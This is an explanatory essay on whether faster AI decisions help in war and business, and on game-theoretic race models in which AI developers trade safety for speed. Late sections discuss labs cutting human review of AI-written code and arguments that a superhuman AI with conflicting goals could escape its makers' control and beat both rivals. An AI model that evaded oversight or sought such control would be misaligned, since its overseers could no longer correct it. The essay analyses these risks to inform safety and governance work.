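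As of 2025, the X-62A still lacked real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The Air Force and Lockheed Martin addressed the lack of sensors in April 2026, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). Agents used an infrared sensor to fly 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, though intercepting an aircraft is easier than fighting one.

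The next problem is combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can't see. In May and June 2025, Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing (2025), controlled a Swedish Gripen E over the Baltic in tests of this kind of combat. The Gripen's maker, Saab, has flown its own agents for about two years and considers them ready for operations. A Saab manager told journalists that the only remaining delay was the time the Swedish military needed to absorb them, which might be "months, or single digits of years", according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). Saab has an interest in presenting its agents as ready, and the US programme manager was more cautious, telling DARPA (2026) that many hard questions remained about how well combat AI performs, and how far pilots can trust it, in the confusion of modern war.

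Speed matters a great deal in a close dogfight because positions change every second and a turn or a burst of gunfire takes effect almost immediately. A pilot's thinking time is a large part of each exchange, and a pilot who falls behind may be shot down before recovering. At long range, thinking time is a smaller part. A missile that travels 50 km at 1,000 metres per second takes 50 seconds to arrive, so launching it half a second sooner cuts the total time by only 1 percent. A pilot gains far more by detecting the other aircraft first and interpreting the radar correctly.

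### Ground campaigns and command staffs

In a land campaign, the decision usually takes up an even smaller part of the time. To use illustrative numbers, suppose a division needs three days to seize a town. Its headquarters takes two hours to choose a plan, and an AI system could do it in a minute.

| | Two-hour decision | One-minute decision |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the plan | 2 h | 1 min |
| Writing and passing on orders | 6 h | 6 h |
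| Moving the troops | 30 h | 30 h |
| Bringing up fuel and ammunition | 10 h | 10 h |
| Fighting, and finding out what it achieved | 24 h | 24 h |
| **Total** | **72 h** | **70 h 1 min** |

Although the headquarters decides 120 times faster, the operation ends less than 3 percent sooner. If software also wrote the orders in one hour instead of six, the total would fall to about 65 hours, a more useful saving of nearly 10 percent. Neither change requires removing the commander. If the commander's approval takes ten minutes, keeping it while automating the rest of the planning adds only ten minutes to an operation of about three days.

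A defender of the OODA loop could reply that a campaign contains many decisions, and delays add up. If twelve two-hour decisions each halted the division, they would take up 24 of the 72 hours, and making each in a minute would shorten the operation by a third. Staffs avoid much of this delay by planning the next move while the troops carry out the current one. The British officer Jim Storr used this overlap to criticize the loop. He reasoned that if a division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, a full cycle should last 36 hours, yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted much faster. He concluded that armies observe and act continuously but decide only occasionally.

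Robert Polk, a US Army major, took up the same problem in *A Critique of the Boyd Theory*, where he asks whether Boyd's ideas are relevant to the Army. He writes that most of the services adopted the four steps simply to describe how command works, and that only the Marine Corps took on more of the theory.

There is evidence that AI can speed up staff work. In DASH 2, a 2025 US Air Force experiment, software recommended courses of action in under ten seconds and produced about thirty times as many options as teams without it. But the extra options also give a staff more to review, and the experiment measured how fast a staff could generate options, not whether a force with such software would win more battles.

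A delay of several hours can lose a battle. At Sedan in May 1940, French commanders took most of a night to launch a counterattack against German infantry who had crossed the river Meuse, and by morning German tanks were crossing too. Boyd counted the German campaign as a case of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle, and it is probably the best example for his defenders. But people made every decision on the German side. The Germans gained their advantage from good communications and from officers who could act without waiting for orders, while the French lost hours to hesitation and slow messages. A machine that saved 30 seconds on each approval would have made little difference to either army.

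Sometimes the slower side has the advantage. A guerrilla force can avoid battle for years until a stronger enemy loses patience and goes home. In Hammond's summary, Boyd's approach includes knowing when to slow down as well as when to speed up.

### Fast decisions in business

Much of the business evidence for fast decisions goes back to Kathleen Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989). She studied eight microcomputer firms whose technology and competitors were changing quickly. She interviewed the chief executive and other top managers at each firm to reconstruct how they had made major decisions, such as whether to launch a product or form an alliance. Some teams decided within about four months, while others took at least six and often more than a year.

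The fast teams used more information than the slow ones and considered more alternatives, and their firms performed better. The fast teams tracked their firm's sales, costs and cash constantly, so they didn't have to begin by finding out how the business was doing. They compared several options at once, while slow teams tended to examine one, reject it and start on another. They consulted an experienced colleague early. When they couldn't agree, the chief executive and the manager most affected decided after hearing everyone.

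Eisenhardt's fast executives examined their choices more thoroughly than the slow ones did, which fits Boyd's emphasis on orientation and counts against the assumption that scrutiny necessarily slows decisions. Still, her study of eight firms in one industry can't establish that speed caused the success, since good managers might produce both. Robert Baum and Stefan Wally (2003) studied 318 chief executives and found that fast decisions predicted later growth and profit. William Judge and Alex Miller (1991) compared biotechnology companies, hospitals and textile firms, and found a link between speed and performance only in biotechnology, where conditions changed fastest. None of these studies tested AI. "Fast" in Eisenhardt's firms also meant a few months, so her results provide little evidence about the value of cutting a manager's approval from ten minutes to one second.

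Being first to market is related to deciding faster, but it is a different advantage, because a company can be first simply by starting earlier. Early surveys found that pioneers kept large market shares for decades. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis pointed out in 1993 that those surveys left out failed companies and relied on surviving ones to say who had been first. They used historical records for about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that almost half of the pioneers had failed and that pioneers' average market share was about 10 percent. The early market leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers and did much better in the long run.

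That result is evidence against the claim that a company must always launch first, but it doesn't show that waiting is safe. Many later entrants succeeded because they invested heavily once they saw that a market existed, and a company that waits without investing may not catch up. An early lead can last where customers find it expensive to switch or a product becomes more useful as more people join. Even then, the advantage comes from launching months earlier, and making individual decisions faster helps only if slow decisions were delaying the launch.

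### When a faster decision changes the outcome

Defenders of the OODA loop can accept most of these cases. If getting inside an opponent's cycle means understanding the situation better and adapting sooner, then the German commanders and Eisenhardt's fast executives both managed it. But one can say the same of almost any winner afterward, so testing the claim would require measuring both sides' cycles before knowing who won. The popular version, that the shorter cycle wins, is easier to test, and it does badly wherever the decision takes up a small part of the total time.

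A faster decision improves the outcome when it meets a deadline that a slower one would miss, and when being on time matters more than any accuracy lost. Accuracy can suffer when people hurry. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, warns that AI used under time pressure can amplify errors and leave fewer chances to calm a crisis. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, similarly argue that institutions may tolerate less evaluation and debate when they rush to adopt AI.

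Suppose, for example, that a machine always acts in time and is right 70 percent of the time, while a person using the machine's advice is right 90 percent of the time but sometimes acts too late. If late and wrong decisions are both worth nothing, the machine alone does better only when the person is on time in fewer than 78 percent of cases (0.70 divided by 0.90).

If a wrong decision instead does as much harm as a right one does good, and a late one still counts as zero, the machine scores 0.70 minus 0.30, or 0.40. The person scores 0.90 minus 0.10, or 0.80, when on time, so the machine does better only if the person is late more than half the time. If lateness itself does harm, as when a missile hits a ship, the machine does better at a lower rate of lateness.

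A captain who has a second and a half to decide about each missile will usually decide too late, and so will a pilot in some close dogfights. A divisional commander who takes ten minutes to make a decision about a three-day operation will almost always be on time, so an army would gain from replacing that commander with a machine only if the machine's decisions were about as good or better.

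## A race model in which developers trade safety for speed

Researchers use race models to study the pressure on companies and states to skip tests and finish an AI system sooner. In these mathematical models, competitors choose how much safety to give up in order to finish first. Dogfights and divisional headquarters are a poor guide to how they will behave, because the pressure there is to make individual decisions faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that a journal published in 2016, sets out the best-known race model.

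### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

1. Each of *n* teams draws a capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Capability stands for talent, money and other resources.
2. Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
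4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels have no effect on the risk.
5. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Enmity, written *e*, is how bad a rival's success is for a team. At 0 the team loses nothing, and at 1 the rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success.

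Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. If *μ* is 10, two teams typically differ in capability by about three points, and dropping every precaution seldom changes who wins. If *μ* is 0.1, the teams are nearly equal and a small cut in precautions can decide the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes *μ* as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it safe.

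Even a team that badly wants to win has a reason to take some precautions. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book on AI, points out that the prize will be worthless to a team that spends nothing on safety. Each team therefore weighs a better chance of winning against a higher risk that its AI will fail. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

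### When no team knows its own capability

In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this case when they wrote, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

All the teams are in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. We can find *s* by considering one team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* while the others keep theirs at *s*.

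1. The team's score rises by *ε*, so it now wins races in which the best rival was ahead by less than *ε*. With one rival, that rival's capability must fall in a strip of width *ε* out of a range of width *μ*, so the chance is about *ε*/*μ*. The answer is the same with more rivals.
2. In each of those races, the rival's win was worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the team, and its own win is worth about *s*. The difference is *es*.
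3. The expected gain from the cut is therefore (*ε*/*μ*) × *es*.
4. The team would have won a share 1/*n* of races anyway, and in those its AI is now less likely to work, by *ε*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*.
5. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *es*/*μ* = 1/*n*.
6. Solving for *s* gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

When *μ* is at least *en*, the formula gives 1 or more and every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

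The number of teams matters because of step 4. One team among ten would win only a tenth of the time, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness, but cutting safety still wins it as many extra races as it would with fewer teams.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team picks a safety level of one half, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, because it wins half the time and half of its wins are safe. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. Without an agreement, they can't both stay at complete safety, because a team that cut its safety by a small amount *ε* would gain about *ε* from its better chance of winning and lose only half of that from the added risk of disaster.

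### When teams learn about themselves and each other

Armstrong and colleagues then work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability (private information) and when every team knows everyone's (public information). In the table, *x* is a team's own capability, Δ is the gap between the two most capable teams, and *k* stands for *e*(*n* − 1) + 1. Safety cannot exceed 1, so any higher value from a formula counts as 1.

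| What teams know | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or 0 if *μ* ≥ *en* |
| Their own capability | *x*/*k* | 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)*k*) if *μ* < *k*; otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) |
| Every team's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)); if *μ* ≥ *e*, add (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) |

When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes more risk than a strong one. The weak team seldom wins, so it seldom suffers the consequences of cutting safety, while a strong team wins often and has more to lose. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 picks 0.2, and one with 1.6 picks 0.8. The stronger team still wins, by 0.8 points to 0.2.

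With public information, the leader works out how high it can set its safety level, *s*, before the second team finds it worthwhile to overtake. To overtake, the second team must accept a safety level at least Δ below *s*. Winning would then be worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, so *s* can be as high as Δ/*e*.

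With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could win only by setting its own safety level below 0.2, and its expected payoff would then be less than the 0.2 it already expects from the leader's success. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model to states racing for a military technology. It gives the second team's safety level as (1 − *e*) times the leader's, where *e* is enmity, which is also 0.2 here. At full enmity the second team takes no precautions, but this does no harm because it loses.

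### Why more information can raise the risk

The formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1, two teams | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1, five teams | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5, two teams | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

In the first row, teams that know nothing choose complete safety, so information can only make them less careful. A team that learns it is weak has less to lose from cutting safety, and stronger teams then have to cut it too to stay ahead. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of 4/3 and sets its safety level at half its capability, which leaves an average risk of one third.

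When capabilities are public, the leading team chooses its safety level according to its lead over its closest rival. A team with a capability of 1.9 would choose a safety level of 0.95 if it knew only its own capability, but 0.1 if it knew that its rival had 1.8. A team with 1.2 would choose 0.6 without knowing its rival's capability, but complete safety if it knew that the rival had only 0.1. A lead of more than one point can't raise safety further, because the leader is already completely safe. In this example, the safety gained by learning that a rival is far behind therefore doesn't make up for the safety lost by learning that a rival is close.

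In the third row, public information is safer than private. Both *μ* and *e* are half their first-row values. The results for no information and public information depend only on the ratio of *μ* to *e*, so they stay the same. But private information becomes much more dangerous, because a team with private information wins only when its rivals are weaker, and weaker rivals take fewer precautions. A team that slowed down for safety might lose to a more reckless rival, which it would regret even if it bore that rival little ill will. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, even the most capable team picks a safety level of only 0.67. With public information, the leader is completely safe whenever the gap is at least 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races.

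When capability matters a great deal, private information is much safer than public information. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 10, the risk is about 1 percent with private information and 10 percent with public information. With private information, the winner is dangerous only if its capability is low, which requires every team to be weak, whereas with public information even a strong winner can be dangerous if the second-best team is close behind.

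Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share more when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep their knowledge secret otherwise, though they add that secrecy can damage the trust needed for an agreement. This advice would be hard to follow because nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for a real race. AI developers today also fall somewhere between the private and public cases, since they release models that anyone can test and keep stronger ones to themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that the gap between released and unreleased models makes restraint harder to sustain.

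Emery-Xu and colleagues look for these effects in the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and could have hundreds by 1959. The United States built its own quickly, and in 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviets had 4. Better information might have calmed that race. New information intensified the satellite race in October 1957, when the launch of Sputnik revealed a close rival and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project. Both cases are decent evidence that information changes how hard governments race, but weaker evidence about safety, since we can't tell from the number of missiles a country builds which precautions it skipped.

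*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind kept choosing the unsafe option, while being ahead tended to make people more careful. This resembles the private-information result, in which weak teams take the most risk. But an unsafe choice in the experiment put only the participant who made it at risk, so it didn't test how people behave when one competitor's mistake ruins everyone.

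### When more teams don't make the race more dangerous

Increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk in every column of the table, most of all when the teams have no information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a later model in which splitting an industry into more firms also shifts resources toward speed.

However, teams without information remain completely safe as long as *en* is no larger than *μ*. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 0.5, a race with up to four teams carries no risk, and a fifth team raises the risk to 20 percent.

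With private information, adding teams can reduce the danger. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the danger from 19 to 44 percent when *μ* is 2, but lowers it from 3 to 1.3 percent when *μ* is 5. The effect reverses at a *μ* of about 3.8. Only weak teams take large risks in this case, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

This is a weak argument for breaking up AI companies, because the risk would rise from 1.3 percent to 22 percent if the five teams in the last example learned one another's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues note that anyone who divided a team would have to make sure the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities, and they think encouraging teams to merge is usually more useful.

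### How the terms translate to battle

In both the model and the military argument, precautions take time, and when one side cuts them, the other has a reason to do the same, much as in a security dilemma. The table compares the model's terms with their counterparts in a race to build AI and in the duel between ships A and B.

| Term | Race to build AI | Duel between two ships |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | Finishing a powerful AI first | Hitting the other ship before it fires |
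| Safety | Tests and other precautions before the finish | Time spent checking the target |
| Disaster | An AI failure that ruins every competitor | Firing at a ferry |
| Enmity | How bad it is if a rival succeeds | How bad it is to lose the ship |

The model fits the duel poorly. In the model, each team wants its rivals to be careful, because a disaster caused by one team harms them all. The captain of ship B does not want ship A to be careful, because B is better off if A's computer wastes its missiles on decoys. A mistake that started a nuclear war would be a disaster for both sides, but most mistakes in a battle would not harm both. The captain may also think that losing the ship is worse than hitting a ferry, which would mean an enmity above 1, outside the model's range.

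Robert Work's worry about machines that decide badly but quickly also applies less strongly in the model. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.1 gets a working AI one time in ten, whereas ship A can sink ship B with a computer that has terrible judgement, provided that B really is the enemy. Recklessness harms the winner more in the race to build AI, so a team has a selfish reason to hold back that a captain may lack.

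The model has no response deadline either. Only the order in which teams finish matters, so if every team added a year of tests, the same team would win a year later with a safer system. But if a ship's crew has 12 seconds to decide, a 20-second check will be too late even if the enemy agrees to check its own targets just as carefully, because the missile is already in the air.

Teams in the model also choose their safety level only once, before the race ends. A reader in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that a laboratory might invest far more in safety once its leaders came to believe their work was becoming dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time. A single choice describes a battle even less well than a laboratory, because a captain faces a new choice with each contact and can switch a gun out of automatic mode the next day.

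The model is therefore about how quickly developers field a technology, though that technology can still be a weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the example of the first atomic bomb, which the physicist Edward Teller feared might ignite the atmosphere. He privately urged the US government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations and tests. Nobody had to make a decision in seconds, but the case meets the model's conditions because the feared disaster would have killed everyone, the precaution took time, and the government worried that Germany would finish first.

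In the model, every cut in safety speeds up development, which isn't always true of real programmes. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight. The Pentagon's head of acquisition later called that malpractice, and the programme still took 25 years from first concept to first operational deployment.

A race to field systems could still shorten deadlines for decisions later on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports the concern that such a race would speed up the development of military AI and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Even if so, a government could slow the race years before any such crisis by agreeing with its rivals to test for longer.

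### Whether safety includes human oversight

The safety level *s* is the probability that the winner's AI doesn't cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues don't specify which precautions produce it, so a fall in *s* doesn't necessarily mean that people lose control. A team could lower *s* by skipping a hardware test while keeping all its human reviewers.

Human oversight belongs in *s* if it delays the finish and makes a disaster less likely. Consider a laboratory where AI agents write most of the research code and employees review it before the next training run. A laboratory that wants to finish first has a reason to cut this review if it takes two weeks, even if it sometimes catches a dangerous fault, as the model predicts. A doctor who approves an AI system's diagnoses after its release doesn't delay the finish. The race to build the system therefore gives nobody a reason to remove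 the doctor, although the hospital might do so to save money.

Some reviews delay development without making the system safer. If the laboratory's employees approve all the code without reading it, the two-week review adds no safety, and the laboratory would do better to drop it even without rivals.

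## Which assumptions decide whether a race cuts safety

Competition pushes developers to cut safety only under certain conditions. People who say it must do so usually assume that safety slows developers down, that the winner gets nearly everything, that coming second is a disaster, and that one racer's accident doesn't harm the others. The duel between ships A and B fits all four assumptions. Checking the target delays the captain's shot, the first hit decides the fight, the loser sinks, and a captain who fires at a ferry by mistake does no harm to the other ship. A race to build AI could differ on all four points.

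### Safety costs speed

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, complete safety lowers a team's score by one point. Suppose it lowers the score by *k* points instead. Dividing every score by *k* doesn't change the finishing order, and the result is the original race with *μ*/*k* in place of *μ*. Teams that know nothing about capabilities then choose a safety level of *μ*/(*ken*). With two teams, *μ* = 1 and full enmity, they choose one half when *k* is 1, and complete safety when *k* is 0.5 or less. In this example, halving the points lost to safety removes all the danger, even though each team still thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster.

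Making the technology itself less dangerous can backfire, however. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, model two states that compete to deploy a risky technology:

1. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which may rise by chance each period.
2. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better.
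3. The most capable version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 can deploy without risk.
4. Winning costs a state nothing, losing costs it *e* (enmity, here below 1), and a disaster costs both states 1.

In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state leads by a level. If the most capable version carries a risk below about 17 percent, both states deploy it as soon as they can. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind prefers to wait. Above 20 percent, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both deploy the weaker version. Cutting the risk from 21 percent to 16 could therefore make a disaster more likely, because both states would start using a version they had avoided. Cutting it further would help, since both would already be using that version. Stafford and colleagues apply this to weapons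 without a human in the loop. Major powers have held back from fielding them partly for fear of terrible mistakes, and a modest improvement in safety might persuade governments to go ahead while the risk is still substantial.

Delay doesn't always make AI safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having one in use. A slower laboratory learns more about safety before training each stronger model, but it also keeps each model in use for longer. If all the danger came from use, and strong models were no more dangerous than weak ones, going slowly would only prolong the exposure.

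### The winner takes nearly everything

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) compares what a developer gets from deploying a powerful AI first with what it gets from coming second. Suppose deploying lowers a developer's payoff by 1, the AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster would lower each side's payoff by 10. The table shows how valuable a safe AI must be for a developer to deploy, depending on how much of that value goes to whoever comes second.

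| Share for second place | Deploying beats coming second above | Deploying makes an expected profit above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 |
| 45% | 20 | 21.8 |

In the top row, deploying an AI worth between 2 and 12 is a bad investment once the deployer counts the possible disaster. Both sides still rush to deploy it, because letting the rival do so would be worse. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". It disappears only when second place gets about 45.5 percent, so an agreement to share the winner's gains would have to split them almost equally.

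*Prizes, Shared Hazard* estimates how much of the rush comes from competing for the prize. In its main scenario, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the risk is about 4 percent. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk, or 69 percent if the risk under racing is assumed to be 25 percent instead. These shares are smaller if the laboratories first count the danger they impose on each other. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from another group's scenario, and the model's author set the strength of the contest to match the assumed speed. The result is therefore a calculation about that scenario, not a measurement of real laboratories.

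Ordinary products seldom offer a winner-takes-all prize, as the record of market pioneers suggests. The case for a race with such a prize is usually military. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a lasting military advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and that the leap would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Nobody knows whether AI could do that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares speculation about it to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

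### Coming second is a disaster

Racers cut corners because of enmity, and in Stafford and colleagues' model, more enmity never makes a disaster less likely. Stafford and colleagues expect that Russia might take risks to catch up with a new American weapon, but that Britain would not.

Enmity also affects which races are most dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that when capabilities are public, a close rival makes the leader take more risks. Stafford and colleagues found that a close race can be safer when enmity is high. A state that is somewhat behind may deploy a technology early, while it barely understands it, because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A state that is very far behind gives up, which is safer still. The two models differ because a reckless competitor that is behind loses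 and does no harm in Armstrong and colleagues' public race, but can win or cause a disaster before the leader acts in Stafford and colleagues' model.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would choose to pause. Each can race, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause and take no risk but fall behind a rival that races. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure how much capability the technology requires, their formulas give these results when converted to enmity:

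- Above 0.39, both states race.
- Between 0.10 and 0.39, each state races if it expects the other to race and pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- Below 0.10, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If the states are twice as unsure about what the technology requires, the two boundaries rise to 0.57 and 0.32, because a head start is then less likely to decide the race. A large lead can also make the two states choose differently. At an enmity of 0.3, for example, a state with a big enough lead pauses, while its rival races because it sees a chance to overtake.

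### Each racer's risk is its own

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a reckless developer endangers only itself. In its model, developers compete in races and tend to copy whoever earns the most. Unsafe developers work *v* times as fast as safe ones, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned. The calculation below is for a short race with a large prize, with earnings measured per unit of time and the prize set to 1.

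1. Two safe developers share the prize and earn 1/2 each. Two unsafe developers earn (1 − *p*)*v*/2 each.
2. Everyone therefore does better if all are safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*.
3. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe one earns nothing and the unsafe one earns (1 − *p*)*v*.
4. If safe and unsafe rivals are equally common, safe developers earn more on average when 1/2 is greater than (1 − *p*)*v* + (1 − *p*)*v*/2, which means that *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

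If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two risk boundaries are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety even without rules. Below 33 percent, developers as a group gain more from the extra speed than they lose from the risk. Competition spreads unsafe work that leaves developers worse off only between these values. This middle range grows with more than two racers, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others. In a long race, steady income matters more than the distant prize, and safe developers usually do better.

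Real people may respond less to risks they bear themselves than the model predicts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment in which participants who fell behind kept choosing the unsafe option. Races lasted nine rounds on average, and the winner received 100 points. Depending on the version, a winner who had always played unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything. Against a rival who always played safe, always playing unsafe was worth about 109, 49 or 12 points over nine rounds, compared with 59 for playing safe. Yet the researchers found no clear difference in behaviour between the 60 and 90 percent versions. They also tested seven language models on the game. The models' choices are weak evidence about how AI-run companies would compete, because a model could reproduce the rules well and still get the score wrong.

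If a catastrophe would hit everyone, making it worse may not discourage developers from rushing. In Tan's example, raising the harm from 10 to 100 leaves the value at which developers rush to deploy at 2, while the value at which deployment makes an expected profit rises from 12 to 102. A developer suffers the same harm whether it leads or follows, so the size of the harm cancels out when it compares the two. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a state that doesn't strike first can expect to avoid the war.

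Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion, although the disaster in their model also hits everyone. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster is possible only while the most advanced firm is ahead of it. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is moderate, they may race or hold back together, and when it is high enough, racing is no longer stable. A leading firm that pauses lets safety research catch up, which makes the firm itself safer. In Tan's model, if one developer waits, its rival deploys at once with the same chance of disaster, so waiting protects nobody. A large shared danger restrains a racer only if holding back reduces that danger.

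### A 10 percent chance of extinction against a 99 percent chance of defeat

In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, leaders accept a 10 percent chance of extinction, perhaps from losing control of AI weapons or leaking an engineered disease, to avoid a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Racing then looks rational if they consider losing the war more than about a tenth as bad as extinction (an enmity above 0.10). But that calculation leaves out the danger from the rival's own project.

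Suppose the rival's project also carries a 10 percent chance of extinction, independent of the first. If both states race, the total risk is 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Racing might also fail to prevent defeat, and might lead the rival to take more risk. The table adds these possibilities one at a time.

| What the government assumes | Extinction: race / hold back | Defeat: race / hold back | Racing is better if enmity is above |
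|---|---|---|---|
| The rival adds no risk | 10% / 0% | 0% / 99% | 0.10 |
| The rival adds a 10% risk of its own | 19% / 10% | 0% / 89% | 0.10 |
| Racing also leaves an even chance of defeat | 19% / 10% | 40.5% / 89% | 0.19 |
| The rival would also take only a 2% risk if nobody hurried it | 19% / 2% | 40.5% / 97% | 0.30 |

The last column shows the threshold, which is the extra risk of extinction from racing divided by the reduction in the risk of defeat. The rival's baseline risk doesn't change the threshold, because the government faces that risk whether or not it races, as in Tan's model. The threshold rises when racing gives less protection or makes the rival more reckless.

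Even so, a government that thinks defeat is half as bad as extinction would race in every row. Leaders have faced worse odds before; Hendrycks and colleagues note that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even". The government would hold back only if it expected the rival to do the same. It would then face no risk of defeat from the rival's AI, so racing would add a 10 percent chance of extinction without making it more secure.

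### When the winner may be the AI

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the technology's future, argued in *Time* in 2023 that people who call AI an arms race overlook the possibility that the AI itself wins. In an ordinary arms race, one side can hope to win by getting ahead. A superhuman AI whose goals conflict with people's might beat both sides, which, she writes, "can make rushing the losing move". She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting because someone else might sprint first, and less carefully.

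Grace's argument works best when losing to the AI would be much worse than losing to a rival. This is easy to believe about companies. Grace remarks that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, though it may matter a lot to the researchers and investors involved. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction is harder to persuade. If it were sure that its rival would otherwise win, it would rush even if the AI had a 90 percent chance of beating everyone, because a 10 percent chance of success is better than none.

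The person on the ice also expects to sprint more carefully than Bob, and Tan works out how such a belief affects the race. Suppose a disaster would do 10 units of damage, and a developer thinks its own AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80. Going first then seems to reduce the expected damage by 1, which equals the cost of deployment in the earlier example. The worse the possible disaster, the more this developer wants to hurry. Both developers may believe their own AI is the safer one, but at most one of them can be right.

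### The "Manhattan Trap" and the rival who doubts the danger

Katzke and Futerman address Americans who want a crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, on the model of the project that built the atomic bomb. Supporters of such a programme assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing self-defeating, for three reasons:

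1. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished.
2. An AI strong enough to defeat any military would be an extreme danger if its makers lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed for such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it.
3. The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

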